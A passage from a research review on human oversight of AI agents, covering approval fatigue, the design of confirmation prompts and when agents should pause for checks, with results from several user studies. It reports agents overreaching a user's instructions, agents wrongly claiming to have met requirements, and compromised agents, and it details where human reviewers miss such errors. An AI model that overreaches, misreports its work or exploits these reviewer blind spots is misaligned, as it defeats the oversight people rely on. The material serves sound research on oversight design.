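A guard that sends 10 actions for review lets half of the danger through unreviewed. A guard that sends every action misses nothing itself, but it leaves the reviewer exhausted for most of the day. A guard between these extremes does best, because the harm caught rises and then falls as the share of actions sent for review increases.

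Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, with scores from fixed rules and a language model. For three assumed capacities, the best policy sent fewer than all actions to the reviewer:

| Capacity | Best share to review | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
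| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states clearly that this is a simulation, and that the curve follows from the assumed reviewer and is not a finding about people. Turan used no human data to set the reviewer's capacity, slope or floor. Some of the assumptions are also doubtful. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. It also never recovers, whereas participants in the brain-imaging study partly recovered overnight. The labels for what counts as dangerous are one author's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions as three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

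The downturn depends on how well the guard identifies actions that are safe enough to skip, as well as on fatigue. If the middle guard in the made-up day had picked its 30 actions at random, about 3 of them would have been dangerous. The reviewer would have caught nearly all 3, fewer than the 5.2 caught by asking about everything, because even a tired reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, while an unreviewed action is never caught. So the model supports asking less only when the guard is good at choosing what to ask about. With a poor guard, both options are bad, but asking about everything may still be better.

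### An experiment with fewer prompts

A direct test would give people different numbers of harmless prompts and then show everyone the same planted action. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary dialogs. The nearest recent experiment on agents is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), but it changed several things at once.

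Yan had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach). One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

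The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. If prompts wear people down, the group with fewer prompts should have blocked more. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them up.

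The rules explain only a little of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they received prompts for most of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants personally approved the other 133.

It is unclear why they approved so many. Dangerous requests were not especially rare among their prompts. The four rules covered 13 of the 18 actions, and 7 of those 13 were overreach, so more than half the prompts would have been bad requests for someone who chose "ask" throughout. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, so they assumed that any request that still reached them was acceptable. Yan did not test this, and stresses that the experiment compares whole designs and cannot isolate the effect of a single feature.

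The result is weak evidence against approval fatigue, because eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The lowest refusal rate in Anthropic's study came after 50 or more. But the result counts against the assumption that cutting prompts will by itself make people more careful with the ones that remain.

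## Experiments on what an approval prompt shows

Even a rested and careful person can approve a bad request if the prompt leaves out what they need to judge it. In the invoice case, nothing about the agent's request looks wrong. To see the problem, the user has to connect three facts: they asked for summary totals only, the agent is about to send report.csv, and the agent built that file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. A conventional prompt shows only the request, or often just a short description of it.

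If an interface shows everything the agent has done, the user has to find the two or three lines that matter. Researchers have therefore tested both how much to show and how to arrange it.

### Four prompts for the same requests

The closest test of the invoice problem is the ledger study by Hossain and colleagues, which compared four interfaces:

- **Short description:** a brief statement of the action, as in a conventional prompt.
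- **Exact arguments:** the description plus the precise details of the tool call.
- **Full log:** all of the above, plus the user's original restriction and every recorded step in time order.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the full log, organised around the consequence of approving.

In the invoice case, the ledger quotes the user's restriction at the top. Below it, the file's history appears beside the details of the pending transfer. Just above the buttons is a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries that support this statement. The ledger does not include a verdict on whether the action breaks the restriction, because that would have given its users a fact that the log's users lacked.

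Each of the 80 volunteers (20 per interface) completed two practice trials before making 12 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or procurement, and came from workflows of up to 12 steps. Of the six unsafe requests, four were cumulative violations, like the one in the invoice case, and the other two had violations visible in the request itself.

| | Short description | Exact arguments | Full log | Ledger |
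|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (raw NASA-TLX) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

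Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points when the prompt showed the ledger instead of the short description, a larger difference than chance would explain. About three quarters of the fall came from adding information, and the rest from reorganising it. Legitimate approvals also fell, by about six percentage points.

### Better judgement or more refusals

Hossain and colleagues do not report $d'$ and $c$, but their counts show that $d'$ rose and $c$ fell at every step, not just between the short description and the ledger. The evidence that participants became more willing to refuse (lower $c$) is much stronger than the evidence that they got better at telling requests apart (higher $d'$).

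If all 240 decisions per interface are treated as independent, $c$ was 0.57 lower with the ledger than with the short description, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.84 for the reduction. $d'$ was 0.52 higher, with an interval from just below zero to 1.06. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made 12 decisions. The approval data alone therefore can't rule out that more information mainly made people cautious. The rise in comprehension makes this less likely, because caution alone would not help people understand what a request would do.

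Even with the ledger, $c$ was slightly above zero, which means participants still leaned towards approval and were not too cautious by the standards of this test. A neutral criterion gives the best results when half of all requests are unsafe and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so moving towards it was an improvement. The same shift might be a nuisance in ordinary use, where nearly all requests are safe.

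The full log added both the user's restriction and the agent's history, so the restriction alone may account for some of the fall in unsafe approvals from 43.3% to 32.5%. Real users have written the restriction themselves and may remember it, so they may gain less from seeing it again. A fifth interface that showed the restriction without the history would have separated the two effects. It would also be easy to build, since it needs no record of where each file came from.

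### Does the arrangement matter?

The full log and the ledger contain the same facts, so any difference in approvals should come from how the facts are arranged. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues put the difference at −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8, after adjusting for task type, workflow length, trial order, and differences between people and scenarios. The interval is compatible with a large benefit, no effect, or a small harm.

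The other comparisons between the log and the ledger are similarly uncertain. The adjusted difference was −1.7 points (−10.9 to 7.5) in legitimate approvals and 5.1 points (−4.1 to 14.8) in comprehension. Participants decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger, but the interval barely excludes zero (0.1 to 11.0 seconds).

Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the study (publicly commit to an analysis before seeing the data), and they describe the results as exploratory. They also do not say whether they assigned people to interfaces at random. With only 20 people per interface, a few unusually careful volunteers in one group could have shifted its results noticeably.

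The results by type of violation offer little support for the idea that the ledger works by connecting earlier steps to the pending action. If it does, it should help most with cumulative violations. Participants approved 22 of 80 of these with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log, a difference of about 9 points. The difference was 7.5 points for violations visible in the request itself (7 of 40 with the ledger and 10 of 40 with the log). It was somewhat larger in 12-step workflows, at about 12 points (13 of 60 and 20 of 60), which does fit the idea, since those logs were the longest to read.

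Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues see this as a failure of the ledger and suggest that one statement may be too compressed to convey a long chain. However, the ledger's rate on these cases, 23%, is about the same as its overall rate. The two interfaces came out equal because people using the log did better on these cases than on the rest, which could easily be chance with only 30 decisions.

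### Summaries that repeat the agent's mistakes

The ledger's statements were always correct in this experiment. A real system would have to work out the consequence itself and would sometimes get it wrong, so Hossain and colleagues want a further study in which reviewers see deliberately faulty summaries. An experiment on finished tasks gives some idea of what that study might find.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants ran tasks themselves and checked the agent's work with its usual display, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12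 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study tried three shorter displays of completed tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display gave a short written account with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

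| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. Participants also spent the most time on wrong answers when they saw the specification. Their comments are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of the steps can encourage this reasoning, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly.

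For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the matching part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement.

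Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, or 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. The new display's small advantage came from two correct answers that participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary one.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, down from 271. The difference was −0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$), with a 95% interval of −1.54 to 0.12. Because the interval includes zero, the improvement in speed is uncertain.

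More worryingly, people's average confidence in the errors they missed rose from 3.64 with the ordinary display to 4.82 with the new interface, on a seven-point scale ($g$ = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the ordinary display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one (3.64 against 5.05), so their doubt was some indication of an error. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases (4.82 and 4.71). A user who rechecks only the answers they feel unsure about would lose that signal. These results come from only 11 missed errors per interface, so they need repeating before anyone relies on them.

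In the ledger study, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log (Brier scores of 0.143 and 0.164). The two studies may differ because of where their summaries came from. The ledger's statements were correct, while the Microsoft team's checklist repeated whatever the agent had claimed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues themselves suspect that the green ticks on unmet requirements contributed to the false confidence. If the source matters, a summary is safer when it comes from an independent record of the agent's actions than from the agent's description of them. Neither study tested this directly, and judging a finished answer is different from approving an action before it happens.

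Showing the steps as a diagram can sometimes help reviewers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had 20 people review completed agent tasks and found that an interactive graph of the steps improved understanding and error detection over a prompt-only condition. But participants succeeded mainly when they checked several sources of evidence against one another. A graph may therefore help people who use it to find what to check, but it may mislead people who assume that a neat graph means the agent did the task correctly.

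### Watching an agent work

Some agents let the user watch them operate a screen and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on websites with dark patterns, which are designs, such as an already ticked box for sharing personal data, that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others by watching recorded video. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to object.

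Averaged over the 16 dark patterns, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. In Tang and colleagues' table of results, avoidance rose with oversight for 10 patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two, although they write that oversight helped with 14 of the 16. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 11 people.

Some of the improvement may be the agent's doing. When the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Under human oversight, avoidance was above 90% for each of those 11. For the five where the agent had stopped to ask, it was much lower:

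| Dark pattern | Person alone | Person overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Apparently compulsory registration | 40% | 25% |

These cases most resemble a confirmation gate because the agent left the decision to the person. Oversight improved four of the five, but people still often went along with the manipulation.

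Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to participants' cautious habit of ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they had not identified the manipulation. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in criterion than in sensitivity. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative after 66% of tasks with the agent, compared with 59% of tasks alone. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that they noticed more with the agent. Because every website contained a dark pattern, the study could not show how often the same caution would have stopped a harmless task.

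The display also took up attention. It showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants said they missed actions while switching between the two. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page, which contained some of the manipulation.

An interface can also interrupt users with a warning. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. Participants noticed a risk 8.6% of the time with a static notice, 20.0% with a persistent reminder and 25.0% with an interactive alert. They correctly identified the problem in 2.7% of cases with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert.

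How much the alert helped depended on the task. Compared with the static notice, it raised the rate of noticing from 9.8% to 50% in a search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Li and colleagues argue that people benefit from an interruption when they can check the agent's work easily. If so, a warning in the invoice case would do little unless the user could quickly see what is in the file.

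Participants who missed the problem often reported trusting the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some took them as a sign of a well-designed system. A prompt that warns users without helping them check could therefore leave them worse off. Since every scenario contained an attack, this study also provides no evidence about false alarms.

### When the reviewer is a language model

*Beyond Accuracy* measured both kinds of error, but its overseers were five language models, not people. It is still useful because it varied the description of an agent's work while keeping the work itself the same.

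In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. Half the recommendations broke one of them. The overseer read customer reviews and accepted or rejected the recommendation. When a recommendation was faulty, one of the reviews always exposed the violation. The accompanying account of the assistant's work, called a procedural trace, ranged from nothing to a detailed walk-through. In the longest version, the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the faulty recommendations broke.

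More detailed traces mostly made the models readier to reject recommendations, without making them noticeably better at telling correct ones from faulty ones. The models caught at least 99% of faulty recommendations at every level of detail, despite the common fear that a thorough-looking trace will lead an overseer to accept faulty work. But the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the longest. Over the same range, $d'$ went from 2.42 to 2.68 and $c$ from −0.94 to −1.58, where a more negative value means a greater readiness to reject.

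However, when a reviewer catches nearly every error, $d'$ has little room to rise, and its value depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. The study also always displayed the evidence of each error, so it could not test whether a convincing trace helps conceal an error, as one might in the invoice case.

Part of the suspicion came from how the evidence was presented. In one version, the reviews did not say which restaurant they were about. Labelling them cut the odds of a false alarm to about a third (an odds ratio of 0.34). Without the labels, about 60% of the models' stated reasons for false alarms were that they could not match a review to a restaurant. The ledger study found no sign that clear connections also reduce wrong refusals by human reviewers. People approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the ledger than with the log, even though the ledger connects each piece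 of evidence to the pending action.

Even with labels, three of the five models rejected more correct recommendations as the trace grew longer. The other two, both from Anthropic, hardly changed. Without labels, the false alarm rate of the worst affected model, a Qwen model, rose from 58% to 96%. It was also almost exactly as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. The models differed so much that there is little reason to expect people to respond like any one of them.

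### What the extra detail costs

The clearest drawback of giving human reviewers more information is the added time and effort. In the ledger study, showing the exact arguments gave the largest reduction in unsafe approvals relative to the added time and workload. Unsafe approvals were 11.7 points lower than with the short description, while decisions took about 7 seconds longer and workload was 4 points higher. With the full log, unsafe approvals fell a further 10.8 points, but decisions took another 15 seconds and workload rose another 13 points. Reorganising the log into the ledger saved about 5 of those seconds but hardly reduced the workload, apparently because reviewers did less searching but still had to read the information.

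These costs matter more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them unsafe, and reviewers behave exactly as they did in the ledger study:

| | Short description | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, of 30 | about 17 | about 7 |
| Safe requests refused, of 970 | about 81 | about 137 |
| Time spent deciding | about 4.5 hours | about 9.2 hours |

Each additional unsafe action that the ledger stops would come with about six wrongly refused requests and take half an hour of attention. That is worthwhile if the unsafe actions are large bank transfers, but not if they are easily reversed edits to a draft.

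The ledger study used short sessions in which half the requests deserved a refusal, and people probably would not behave the same way over 1,000 requests. In Anthropic's test, each person saw only one dangerous command, and people refused it far less often after 50 prompts than at the start. A prompt that takes 33 seconds to read properly may tire people sooner than one that takes 16, or they may stop reading the extra detail and decide as quickly as they would with the shorter one. No experiment has yet compared detailed and short prompts over a long series of mostly harmless requests, so nobody knows how much of the ledger's advantage would last.

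## Experiments on when an agent should stop and ask

An agent can also save a reviewer's attention by stopping less often. Checking every step can take as long as doing the task by hand, and checking only at the end risks having to start over, so an agent might instead pause at a few chosen points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of every action as already becoming hard to sustain, and lists alternatives such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible actions.

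### When one question is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the decision to take a single action, ask first, or do nothing as a problem of expected utility. Its example, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The program then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

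Each option has one value if the user wants the action and another if they don't. Here is a made-up set of values on Horvitz's scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

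$$EU(\text{act}) = p \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

and the other two options work the same way. The program picks the option with the highest expected utility. With these values, it should do nothing when $p$ is below about 17%, ask when $p$ is between 17% and 87.5%, and act when $p$ is higher. The upper threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{b}{b + c}$$

where $b$ is what asking gains over acting when the user does not want the action (0.7 here), and $c$ is what asking loses when they do (0.1).

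The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is busy with other work and asking is worth 0.1 less either way, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 33% and 75%. For a large bank transfer, a wrong action is so much worse than a needless question that $b$ might be 0.97 and $c$ only 0.01, so the agent should ask unless it is about 99% sure.

Horvitz also studied when LookOut should interrupt. He found from data on several users that people wanted more time with longer messages before it offered help, and he built this delay into the program. He did not test whether people did better with LookOut than with a program that asked at other times.

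This is difficult to apply to current agents because the agent needs a good estimate of $p$. With the thresholds above, an agent as overconfident as the puzzle agent in an earlier section would hardly ever ask. The calculation also treats each action separately, but an error early in a long task can spoil every later step.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues extended the problem to multi-step tasks. They first watched eight people supervise three real agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Being able to take over at any time didn't solve this for most of them, because they still didn't know when to look.

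The participants mostly followed the same four stages:

1. **Confirm:** look at the current result and decide whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go back and inspect the steps in order until the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent what went wrong.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats that step and the ones after it.

All 40 trials included the first stage, 35 reached the second and 33 the third. Exceptions included two people who knew the game Overcooked well and went straight to the likely mistake, and two trials in which people preferred to fix a small error in the file themselves.

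Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model of expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$, and the next checkpoint comes after step $j$. Each step $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$ if everything before it is right, and once one step is wrong, the task stays wrong until somebody fixes it. The chance that the whole stretch is right, and the chance that its first error is at step $m$, are

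$$P = \prod_{k=i+1}^{j} p_k, \qquad f_m = (1-p_m)\prod_{k=i+1}^{m-1} p_k$$

Let $V(i)$ be the lowest expected time needed to finish from verified step $i$. If each stage takes the same time at every step, the expected time with the next checkpoint at $j$ is

$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} f_m\Bigl[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\Bigr]$$

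The user always spends time confirming at a checkpoint. If the steps being checked are right, the agent continues with the rest of the task. Otherwise, the user inspects each step up to the first error and corrects it, and the agent redoes everything from there to the checkpoint. The redone steps can fail again, so the calculation restarts from the last step known to be right.

$V(i)$ is the smallest $T[i,j]$ over all possible next checkpoints $j$. Dynamic programming computes it backwards from the last step $N$, where $V(N) = 0$ because no steps remain. The algorithm finds the best next checkpoint from step $N-1$, uses that to find the best one from $N-2$, and so on back to the start. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules that end with a check, but the algorithm only has to evaluate 136 stretches between checkpoints. It can leave out correction time when choosing the schedule, because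 the user has to correct each error no matter when they find it.

### A two-step example

In a hypothetical two-step task, confirming takes 5 seconds, diagnosing a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20. The comparison leaves out correction time and the first run of the two steps, which are the same under either schedule.

At 90% accuracy per step, let $x$ be the expected time for one step with its own check. The user confirms, and one time in ten also has to diagnose the step, wait for the agent to redo it, and start again:

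$$x = 5 + 0.1(5 + 20 + x), \quad \text{so } x \approx 8.3$$

Checking each step therefore takes about 16.7 seconds in total.

Now suppose the user checks only at the end, and call the expected time $y$. The first step is wrong with probability 0.1, which means diagnosing one step, redoing both and starting over. The first step is right and the second wrong with probability 0.09, which means diagnosing two steps, redoing one and then checking that one again:

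$$y = 5 + 0.1(5 + 40 + y) + 0.09(10 + 20 + 8.3), \quad \text{so } y \approx 14.4$$

The same calculation at 70% accuracy gives the opposite ranking:

| Accuracy per step | Check each step | Check once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.7 s | 14.4 s |
| 70% | 35.7 s | 40.8 s |

The two schedules take equally long at about 83% accuracy. (The 40.8 seconds assume that the user goes back to a single final check after a restart. If they switch to checking each step at that point, the figure is 39.3.)

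Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a 16-step image-editing task. When accuracy was 70% or less per step, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly as accuracy rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. When they made four steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, the best schedule had more checks there.

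The checkpoint that saves the most time may come when the work is hard to judge, such as halfway through cropping an image. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all its changes together. A designer could combine the two ideas by allowing checkpoints only at the ends of such units, although the schedule might then take slightly longer.

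### Missed errors and actions that cannot be undone

In this model, a check always reveals whether the work so far is right, but real checks often don't, as the browser-agent study in the previous section showed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they resolved the defect. It tests these with programming tasks that contain a blatant defect, a silent one or none. The model includes only whether people resolve the defect, and assumes that they always do when they check.

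A missed error may also do more damage when there are more checkpoints. In the model, all steps before a passed checkpoint count as correct, so a user who later finds a problem searches only the steps after it. If the user in the invoice case glances at report.csv when the agent creates it and misses an error, they will later search the steps after the file's creation and not find the cause.

The model also measures every loss in time. A shopping agent can redo a wrong search in 20 seconds, but an agent can't take back an email to an auditor. Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk in the loss from redoing a step, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions regardless of accuracy.

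In the two-step example, suppose the first step builds a file, the second sends it, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. A check between the steps takes 5 seconds and stops the agent from sending a bad file in about one task in 100. By the model's formula, the check is worthwhile if having to undo the second step would be at least as bad as losing about 490 seconds, or eight minutes. Most people would surely spend eight minutes to avoid leaking a company's invoices. So even very accurate agents should often stop before an irreversible action, although the time-saving schedule would have them check only at the end.

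Letting people undo more of an agent's work would reduce how often it needs to stop and ask. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 people used both an ordinary conversational agent and a system that showed them checkpoints and which steps they could reverse. On average, they rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with the checkpoint system and 4.63 with the ordinary agent. These ratings measure how much control people felt they had and do not show that they recovered from more errors.

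### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule of intermediate checks against a single final check with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked. For each type of task, they did one trial with intermediate checks and one with only a final check. The two trials had similar content and the error in the same place.

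Average completion time fell from 264.70 seconds with the final check to 228.86 with intermediate checks, a reduction of 13.54%. The saving varied by task:

| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Final check only | Intermediate checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 272.9 s | 225.3 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 233.3 s | 215.9 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 313.5 s | 264.5 s | 15.6% |

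The time saved by intermediate checks depended even more on where the error occurred. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This is to be expected, because an early error found only at the end means redoing most of the task, while a late error leaves little to redo and the earlier checks have found nothing.

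Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, and seven preferred the final check. Most (77%) disagreed that the intermediate checks disrupted their work. Each intermediate check was also 38% quicker on average, since people only had to consider the latest steps.

These results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use, because the 36-second saving comes from six paired trials that all contained an error. The seventh trial had no error, but participants did it with only one of the two schedules, so it could not be paired. At the accuracies in the table, the agent would complete about a third of tasks without error, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. If the checks added 15 seconds to each error-free task, the average saving across all tasks would be about 19 seconds.

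The participants had also just seen an error in six of seven trials, so they had good reason to want more checks. Some said they would want fewer for trivial tasks, or once an agent had proved reliable.

The agent's execution time, which the researchers had fixed in advance, made up about 78% of the measured time. Seven trials at the reported average of 247 seconds would take nearly half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so Zhou and colleagues may have added some of the execution time by calculation instead of making people wait. Either way, a minute of waiting is much less of a burden than a minute of checking if the user can do something else meanwhile. Such a user might prefer a slower task with one interruption to a faster one with four. Horvitz's framework can represent this preference because the value of asking depends on what the user is doing, but the time model weights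 waiting and checking equally.

No group in the experiment checked every step, so the evidence against doing so comes from simulation. Zhou and colleagues simulated a range of schedules that placed checks at random, running each one 5,000 times. Runs with very few or very many checks took longer than runs with a moderate number. Their own schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had about the same number of checks. So when a task's steps are all about equally reliable, choosing roughly the right number of checks seems to matter more than placing them exactly.

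The experiment measured completion time. A person can finish sooner without getting better at telling good work from bad, so the result provides little evidence about trust calibration.

### Checking the plan, the actions, or both

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured calibration and also tested a checkpoint before the agent took any action. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into an action. The researchers assigned 248 people recruited online to one of four groups. One group accepted the plan and actions unchanged, another could edit the plan, a third could correct each action before and after it ran, and a fourth could do both.

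Each participant did six tasks in a simulated environment with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. The agent's plans for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair were flawed. Its plans for setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan were correct. People in a pilot study had considered the three tasks with flawed plans riskier than the other three, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality.

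He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. The calibration score was about 0.50 in all four groups, so neither kind of involvement improved it.

Half of the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would also score 0.50. The participants were not far from doing so. In the two groups that could not edit the plan, people trusted about 87% of the correct plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. If one treats distrust as a refusal, their sensitivity, $d'$, was about zero. (This calculation pools different people and tasks, so it is only approximate.)

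He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of what the task required. The clearest example is the currency task, where the user wanted two exchanges but the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. With the unedited plan, nobody got a correct result, yet 80% to 89% of people trusted it.

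However, recognising that flaw required remembering a rule about this agent from the tutorial. To someone who had forgotten the rule, the plan would have looked fine because it described both exchanges. This problem is realistic, since users of real agents often don't know how a written instruction will turn into an action, but it is different from failing to notice bad reasoning.

The scoring also makes some people look worse calibrated than they were, and others better. The credit card plan had a flaw, but it led to the correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. People who trusted it to produce a correct result were usually right but were scored as wrong. The trip plan had the top rating but led to a correct result only 6% of the time, and people who trusted it were scored as calibrated.

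He and colleagues also compared people's trust in the execution with whether the result was correct. The resulting score was about 0.65 in every group, after they excluded tasks in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse. By this measure too, involvement did not help people recognise when the agent had failed.

The effects on the results themselves were mixed. This table shows the percentage of tasks with a correct outcome:

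| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card (flawed plan) | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Television repair (flawed plan) | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flights (correct plan) | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

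The differences between the averages could all be due to chance. Editing the plan helped a little in the currency task, where the mistake was in the plan. Correcting the agent's actions couldn't help there, because participants could not add a step once the agent had started. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out, so only participants who could correct its actions had much chance of a good result.

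Involving people also did harm. The alarm plan was correct to begin with, but people who edited it lowered its average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and fewer of them got a correct outcome. This resembles refusing a legitimate request at a gate, except that the person makes a correct plan worse instead of just blocking it.

Editing plans raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and correcting actions also added effort. People were less confident in whichever stage they took part in. Their trust was no better matched to the agent's results, although lower confidence might have been warranted because the agent was correct only about half the time.

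### Approving a plan compared with approving actions

The middle two columns of the table come closest to directly comparing control over a plan with control over single actions. Correct outcomes averaged 53% with control over actions and 47% with control over the plan, but the difference varied so much by task that the average isn't very informative. Participants could also edit and override, so the study tested something more demanding than an approve button.

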